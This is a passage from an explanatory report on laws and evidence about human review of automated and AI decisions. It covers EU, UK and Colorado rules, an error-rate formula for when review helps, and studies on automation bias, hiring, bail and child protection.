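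The AI Act's oversight rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) says legislators separated the AI Act changes from the rest because the original deadlines were close. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

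Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and biometric identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date might apply to the hospital's ranking software if it counts as a medical device. Until Article 14 applies, regulators can't fine anyone for breaching it, and nobody can measure how compulsory compliance affects the number of bad decisions.

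### The UK's appeal after the decision

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

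Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for especially sensitive information, such as health data. The hospital's ranking system would therefore need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. The bank's software would not have to meet these conditions if it used only ordinary financial data.

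Uber's automatic suspensions could therefore be lawful in the UK today if the company offered these safeguards and complied with the rest of data protection law. A driver suspended by mistake would still bear much of the cost. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives an organisation up to one month to act on a challenge, and two more if the case is complex. A driver who usually makes £600 a week would lose about £2,600 if suspended for one month and £7,800 if suspended for three.

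Appeals also help only the people who make them. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 950 mistakes in place, unless the lender used those 50 cases to find out what was wrong with its software. The ICO's draft sensibly recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system.

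### The ICO's tests for meaningful involvement

The UK safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions, which the law defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". A token reviewer therefore does not exempt a decision from the safeguards. The bank's reviewer, who has 30 seconds for each case, would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But if the bank claimed that the review was meaningful, the woman might never learn that she had a right to challenge the refusal.

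*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out the ICO's proposed tests for human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision before the organisation applies it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO applies the same approach to recruitment, where a recruiter who only approves the software's choices would not count as human involvement.

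These tests apply to every decision. Spot checks don't count, because nobody reviews the other cases. Designing the system doesn't count either, since the designer can't affect a particular person's result. The ICO recommends keeping a record of how the human took part.

In one of the ICO's examples, a manager is meaningfully involved because they review an employee's clocking-in records before deciding to issue a warning for lateness. A decision about a factory worker's pay is solely automated if an algorithm sets the pay for each shift from predicted productivity and nobody reviews the result. A case in which a manager reviews the predicted productivity but has no independent way of checking it would be harder to classify.

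Article 22A, in *Rights of the data subject*, requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO says reviewers may find profiles difficult to explain or challenge. A manager can check a record that someone arrived at 9.20 more easily than a prediction that they will be less productive next week.

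The tests are not final. The ICO's *Technology* page gave spring 2026 as the planned publication date, but on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will also inform a statutory code of practice. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator has asked for evidence on AI agents, including how companies log what the agents do and who is legally responsible for the data.

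According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, ministers can also use regulations to clarify what counts as meaningful human involvement. This could replace a vague term with a firm minimum, but a future government could also lower the threshold to accept rather superficial reviews.

### Colorado's limited right to a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, education or access to certain services, not just when software "solely" makes the decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A lender therefore can't avoid the law by having an employee sign each refusal. This seems a better trigger than the absence of a human, because a company can fake human involvement more easily.

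The definition of human review is also strict. The reviewer must have training for the job, the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". For the loan applicant, the reviewer would have to look at her actual payments as well as the score.

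But the company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law does not define that phrase. If a review costs $40 and 500 people ask for one, a large bank could hardly call the $20,000 bill unreasonable, but a small lender might. A company might also argue that a $40 review of a $30 fee is never worth the cost. The attorney general must adopt rules to clarify the right by 1 January 2027, and those rules could make it much stronger or weaker.

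The 2026 law replaced a 2024 act that would have required companies using high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments. Mondaq (2026) describes the change as a shift towards disclosure, correction of data and human review. Individual appeals can't fully replace impact assessments. An assessment could reveal that the software refuses people from one district twice as often as equally reliable borrowers elsewhere, while someone reviewing a single refusal would see only one plausible score.

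The law would do little for some of the people in the earlier examples. A hospital covered by federal health privacy rules is largely exempt for patient care, so a patient low on its waiting list would get only a general notice that the hospital uses such technology. The provisions on work apply to employment and to relationships that could become employment, which probably excludes drivers who are independent contractors. The law also excludes technology used to prevent fraud, the reason for many of Uber's suspensions.

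Enforcement looks modest. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must normally give a company 60 days to fix a problem, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so the total could be large if a company wronged thousands of people. But for the first financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the work, which funds less than half of a full-time post.

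The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Weapons

Rules on weapons are vaguer about the human's role. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might therefore meet the requirement by deciding to use a weapon in a particular area for an hour, even if the weapon then chose its own targets. States have discussed such weapons in UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General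 called for one by 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement.

### Trigger, power, timing and penalty

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer's power | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Make or change the decision | Before it takes effect, or on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
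| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system, with or without a human signature | Override an output or stop the system | While the system is in use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Change the decision | On request afterwards, normally within a month | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
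| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences an important decision with an adverse outcome | Approve, change or override the decision | On request afterwards, if commercially reasonable, from January 2027 | $20,000 per violation, normally after 60 days to fix the problem |

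## When a human check reduces errors and when it adds them

All four laws let a reviewer change the software's decision. The reviewer can fix mistakes, but will sometimes also change a decision that was right. Review reduces errors only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils, which depends heavily on how accurate the software already is.

### The errors that remain after review

Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer leaves e(1 − c) of the errors in place and adds (1 − e)f new ones. The error rate after review is therefore:

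e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 loan applications, and a reviewer who checks them all corrects 40% of the wrong decisions but also overturns 2% of the correct ones.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

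The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but when the software is accurate, there are few errors to find and thousands of correct decisions the reviewer could wrongly change. The doctor who changed 50 of the hospital's 1,000 rankings had almost the same c (42%) and f (2.1%) as this reviewer.

Review breaks even when it corrects as many errors as it adds, so that ec = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives:

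e = f ÷ (c + f)

For this reviewer, the break-even AI error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 4.8%. Review reduces errors when the AI's error rate is above that and adds them when it is below.

Whether a human check reduces errors depends on the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the mistakes they see but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. Reviewing every case would raise the total number of mistakes from 100 to 258. If the reviewer sees only the 300 cases that people appeal, and 60 of those are mistakes, the error rate among them is 20%. The reviewer would then correct 24 mistakes and add about five, lowering the total to about 81.

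### When missed errors do more harm

The break-even rate treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose software clears 10,000 scans as healthy, but 1% of the patients are ill. The reviewer finds 40 of these 100 patients and sends 198 healthy people for a second scan they don't need. Most patients would probably accept the extra scans to catch those 40 cases.

If a missed illness does k times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, review reduces total harm when kec is greater than (1 − e)f. In this example, 40k must exceed 198, so k must be at least about 5. If k is 20, the harm falls from 2,000 units (100 × 20) to 1,398 (60 × 20 + 198), even though the number of errors more than doubles. The break-even error rate becomes f ÷ (kc + f), which is about 0.25% when k is 20.

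Choosing k is a value judgement, and the people affected may disagree about it. A bank may care most about loans that customers never repay, while an applicant cares most about being wrongly refused. The benefit of the review also has to justify the reviewer's pay.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer must notice an error before correcting it, so c is the share of errors the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those the reviewer corrects. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do and intervening. In one of their examples, software transcribes and scores job interviews but makes more transcription mistakes for some applicants. A recruiter can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.

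If the recruiter notices half of the wrong scores and corrects 80% of those, c is 40%. Better training might help the recruiter notice more of them. But a recruiter who lacks the authority to change a score, or the time to listen to the interview, may correct only 40% of the errors they notice, in which case c would be 40% even if they noticed every error.

A reviewer can also raise c by trusting the software less, but this usually raises f as well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice in general. The table applies the theory to three invented reviewers who are equally good at telling right advice from wrong but differ in how much they trust the AI.

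| Reviewer | c | f | Break-even rate | Errors if e is 1% | Errors if e is 5% | Errors if e is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 121 | 439 | 1,633 |
| Moderate | 40% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 258 | 490 | 1,360 |
| Sceptical | 60% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 643 | 779 | 1,287 |

A reviewer's scepticism is useful when the AI is wrong a fifth of the time but does a lot of damage when the AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, so counting overrides is a poor way to judge reviewers. Reviewers have to get better at telling which outputs are wrong to do better at every error rate.

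### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) includes enough detail to estimate c and f for real reviewers. In the study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart.

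The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the AI. The AI alone was right in 90.9% of the readings. The clinicians still gave the right answer about 67% of the time when the AI was wrong, and they went wrong in about 0.7% of cases when it was right. These figures give a break-even rate of about 1%. If c and f stayed the same, these clinicians would therefore reduce errors even if the AI were wrong only once in 50 scans.

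One likely reason is that the clinicians could read each patient's medical history, while the AI analysed only the scan. Information the software lacks can raise c without raising f. A doctor who moves a woman up the waiting list because her kidneys are failing has a much better reason to override the software than one who just distrusts it.

The AI's errors also misled clinicians. On the scans it got wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time alone and about 67% with its help. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. These readings made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the AI-assisted round.

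Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of hiding the software's diagnosis in the range where it misled people more often than it corrected them, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77 and total mistakes from 290 to 265, but readers would also have lost 27 useful corrections. The real gain could be smaller, because they calculated this from existing readings and chose the range using the same data. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested a similar idea for ranking patients by urgency, also with simulated decisions.

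The test was easier than clinical work in some ways, because the clinicians looked for only one injury. Some of the researchers also worked for an AI company or had a patent on the software. A hospital should therefore estimate c and f for its own staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital also needs to learn the correct diagnosis later, or it can't tell good overrides from bad ones.

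The AI's error rate can also depend on its users. In an experiment described in the same review, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' advice on whether to take a biopsy was no more accurate after they saw the AI's result.

### Automation bias and its causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them. A reviewer who sees only the software's warnings is particularly prone to errors of omission, because the software gives no warning when it misses a danger.

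Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

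Based on these figures, inexperienced readers would raise the error rate on the 40 later mammograms from 30% to about 38%, while very experienced readers would lower it only to about 29%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can influence a reader, but not how many errors a real clinic would make.

Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. Operators check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. So c probably falls as e falls, which makes review of very accurate software even less useful than the formula gives for a fixed c.

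*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found signs of this in an experiment where people oversaw an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself. Immediately after the agent had visibly failed at another task, people resolved 12 of 24 subtle defects in its work. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they resolved only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success might make people less careful. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect.

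*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer with 30 seconds for a loan application may not have time to find the payslip that would show the score is wrong. More time should raise c if the reviewer uses it to look at independent evidence, but probably won't help much if they only look at the score for longer.

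Telling people about the bias seems to help little. Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. The clinicians still made errors by following it, and none of the 20 interviewed afterwards accepted that it had misled them.

Automation bias is a problem for the EU AI Act, which requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it and is partly caused by working conditions there. They add that the bias is hard to prove in court because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

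People can also trust AI too little. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions, on topics such as skin cancer and fake videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They may resist good advice partly because they become attached to an answer they have already given, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer first has no earlier answer to defend.

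### Explanations and evidence

Explanations meant to help reviewers can also make wrong advice sound convincing. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes a randomised study in which image-based explanations did not meaningfully protect clinicians from the influence of biased AI models.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured how often people accepted correct AI advice or rejected incorrect advice. They did so 61.8% of the time with a simple recommendation and 66.9% of the time when the AI also gave explanations and more detail, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice.

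Giving people evidence they can check looks more promising than giving them explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. It also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt cases in which the person sued had not responded, and to check whether each case met seven legal requirements. Students using an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which linked its recommendations to highlighted passages in the court files, did half of the reviews. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took about 26% less time per requirement.

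| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, and together they did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. The margins were small, though, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that they were statistically significant. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four.

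### When the AI is better than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest overview of the laboratory evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different scales, it uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

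| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two did better alone than both did together. In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

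The experiments behind this average differed widely, and many tasks were unlike the work of a trained official. But the average is still a strong reason not to assume that adding a person makes an accurate system safer. If the law forbids full automation, the relevant comparison may instead be between the combination and people alone, and the combination did much better.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The results don't show that, because they compare each human-AI combination only with the AI it used. In the loan example, reducing the AI's error rate from 5% to 1% means the review adds more errors than it removes, but the total after review still falls from 490 errors to 258. Even if the reviewer stopped noticing any errors and still changed 2% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, the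 total would be 298.

Studies of language models also show that a weaker reviewer may add little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement from AI help.

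Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could help OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people answered questions that tested, among other things, factual knowledge and the ability to detect deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%, so even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached only about 78%.

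The best practical method, which used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was low enough, reached 69.3%. However, the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers on the hardest questions raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right. A reviewer is most needed on the questions the AI got wrong, and there was no statistically significant gain on those.

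The participants were ordinary people, and experts might have found more of the errors. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which leaves reviewers with fewer to correct.

Berger and colleagues propose having one person decide without seeing the AI's answer. If that person and the AI agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. In a simulation using existing decisions, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data.

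This method is less suitable when the main goal is catching the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's advice directly. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If missing an AI error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer, showing people the advice directly could still be the better choice.

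### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures the total number of errors but not how they are distributed among applicants. The total might fall even if a reviewer corrected mistakes mainly for applicants who write fluent letters and added mistakes mainly for those who don't.

It also leaves out reasons for human review that have little to do with accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who separates problems of dignity and responsibility from compliance in debates about human control of weapons. The woman whose bank refused her a loan may want to explain that she missed two payments while she was in hospital. If her explanation leads the bank to a better decision, c in the formula is higher. But she may have a claim to be heard even if the bank's answer stays the same.

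Legitimacy is a further reason for human review. Before the state takes away their benefits or freedom, people may reasonably want an official who can give reasons and answer for the decision, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. A reviewer who confirms each case in 30 seconds hardly provides this, since nobody has listened to the person or thought about the reasons.

These values can conflict with accuracy. If the bank reviews all 10,000 applications when its software is wrong 1% of the time, 158 more people get a wrong decision, and they deserve respect too. Review on request is a better compromise in this case because it gives a hearing to everyone who asks for one and, in the appeals example, also reduces errors.

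## What happened when people reviewed AI decisions

Most studies of human review in real offices compare people who have an AI's advice with people who don't, because courts and welfare agencies are rarely willing or legally able to leave a decision to software. This comparison shows whether the AI helps the people using it, but not whether human review makes the AI safer, which is the purpose of an oversight rule.

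### Hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether reviewers stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality, unlike the "fair" ones.

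1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic AI. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without an AI slightly favoured women, while those with the fair AI favoured neither gender. Those with the generic AI, which gave men much better grades, favoured men. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

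But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the people who had no AI, though most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show that removing the reviewers would have helped. The generic AI strongly favoured men and people followed it only weakly, so it would probably have discriminated more without them. The reviewers let discrimination through, but they may also have reduced it. Human oversight may still perpetuate discrimination, as the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), warns.

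Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. People's stated preferences did affect their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. Participants also had only a few euros at stake and no employer to please. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so reviewers in a real bank might do better or worse depending on what the bank wants.

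Results were more encouraging at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software picked 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through this list before searching the database, or skip the list and only search.

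Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men. A result of 1 means the rates were equal, and 0.8 means recruiters contacted women at 80% of the rate for men.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
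| Recruiters who looked at the list, all their candidates | 0.85 |
| The candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| The candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list therefore came closest to equal rates, but they chose when to use it, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it looked. The AI's own choices were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all jobs together (0.70), so they must have been less balanced for the jobs where recruiters skipped it. The difference in jobs, rather than the list itself, may explain some of the list users' small advantage over recruiters who only searched.

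Comparing candidates within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top candidates scored 0.71 and the people the recruiters chose from it scored 0.79. This is better evidence that the reviewers corrected part of the imbalance.

The study doesn't show who got the jobs. Equal contact rates also don't necessarily mean fair treatment, because the database includes both nurses and plumbers, and the ratio depends partly on which of them employers are looking for. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers found that candidates were no less likely to respond positively when a recruiter's selection was more balanced. This is some reassurance that recruiters weren't contacting unsuitable women to improve the figures.

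The two studies' results may differ because the reviewers had different tasks. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, and its recruiters could add people the software had missed. In the Commission's experiment, the screen showed gender with a grade beside it, and reviewers could only choose between the two candidates shown.

Many employers seem to give reviewers even less to do. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Most believed their software only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, because hiring managers were unlikely to look properly at candidates with low scores.

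In one of the ICO's case studies, the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The likely reason is workload. Another example in the ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one recruiter more than 20 working weeks.

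A manager who reads only the files the software marked green can reject a weak candidate it overrated but will never find a strong one it underrated. Underrated candidates are therefore the least likely to get a human check, though they have the most reason to want one.

Employers' own accounts are much more positive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These organisations used AI for many purposes, so the figures don't directly contradict the findings on recruitment. But the employers who spoke to the regulator also thought people were making the decisions. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

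The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator did not audit them. Those who agreed to talk may have been more careful than average, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The regulator didn't study outcomes, so it doesn't know how many good candidates missed out on a job because nobody read their application. Most of the employers probably don't know either, since only a few regularly checked their results for bias.

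### Bail and sentencing

American judges often see a risk score before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. One of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors, mainly age and criminal history, to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence on tools that give courts recommendations, including the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. The court received the tool's recommendation in only some cases, and when it did, its decision matched the recommendation about 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change how often the court was too lenient with people who went on to offend or too harsh with people who did not. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

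The trial is weaker evidence about judges in general than this description suggests, because it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*. It could also have missed a modest effect. If half the cases were in each group and about 30% of defendants got into trouble, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points either way. A two-point change would still matter in a court that handles 20,000 cases a year, because it would mean a different outcome for 400 people.

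Even when a judge's decisions match the score's recommendations in 70% of cases, the judge may have planned to release most of those defendants anyway. To measure the score's influence, researchers have to compare this figure with how often the judge reached the recommended decision without seeing the score.

The same research also found that the tool's recommendations were worse than the judge's unaided decisions, because following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. This result matters more for oversight than the previous one. Following every recommendation in this court would apparently have harmed some defendants, so there was a good reason to let a person depart from them.

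Comparisons like this are difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge jails a harmless person because of a high score, the mistake will never appear in the records. Researchers have to estimate these missing outcomes, for example by comparing judges who receive similar cases but release people at different rates.

Judges may also rely less on a score over time. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the policy had no effect on racial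 disparities in detention.

Kentucky's law also encouraged judges to release people with low or moderate scores, so the study measures the effect of the whole reform, not just the score. But Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in the score's influence in Virginia, where judges see a score when sentencing. That influence should have grown if judges were becoming too dependent on the software.

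Judges who depart from a score help some defendants and hurt others. In Virginia, defendants' age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score would suggest, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than others with the same score. The judges may have known something relevant that was not in the data, but racial bias would produce the same pattern.

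Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, studied 62 judges and found that a minority used their discretion to make better bail decisions than the algorithm did. These judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely helps to predict misconduct, so jailing these defendants did very little for public safety.

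When a judge wrongly releases someone, the harm falls on a future victim. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges were particularly prone to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In their simulation, replacing the judges' choices with those of an algorithm built for the task could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that the algorithm decides. When judges can ignore it, the gains can largely disappear, as they seem to have done in Kentucky.

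### Child protection

The most promising field evidence comes from one county in Colorado. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Grimon and Mills tested a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 by how likely the child is to be taken into foster care within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, teams could see the scores for some households but not others, chosen at random. The sample included 4,681 children.

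Children whose teams could see the scores went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer to 2% more. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that was just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial but not this way of combining them, which makes the result somewhat less convincing.

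Because of a technical fault, the team tried to look up the score but couldn't see it for about 11% of the children who should have had one. Those children did about as well as the comparison group, which suggests that the score itself made the difference.

The teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They didn't investigate more families overall or concentrate on children with high scores. The tool summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation, which the social workers could see. Their notes suggest that with the history already summarised, they talked more about what had changed in the family.

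The workers learned in training why they shouldn't simply follow the score. A child with no history might get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if someone clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might get a high score even though the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

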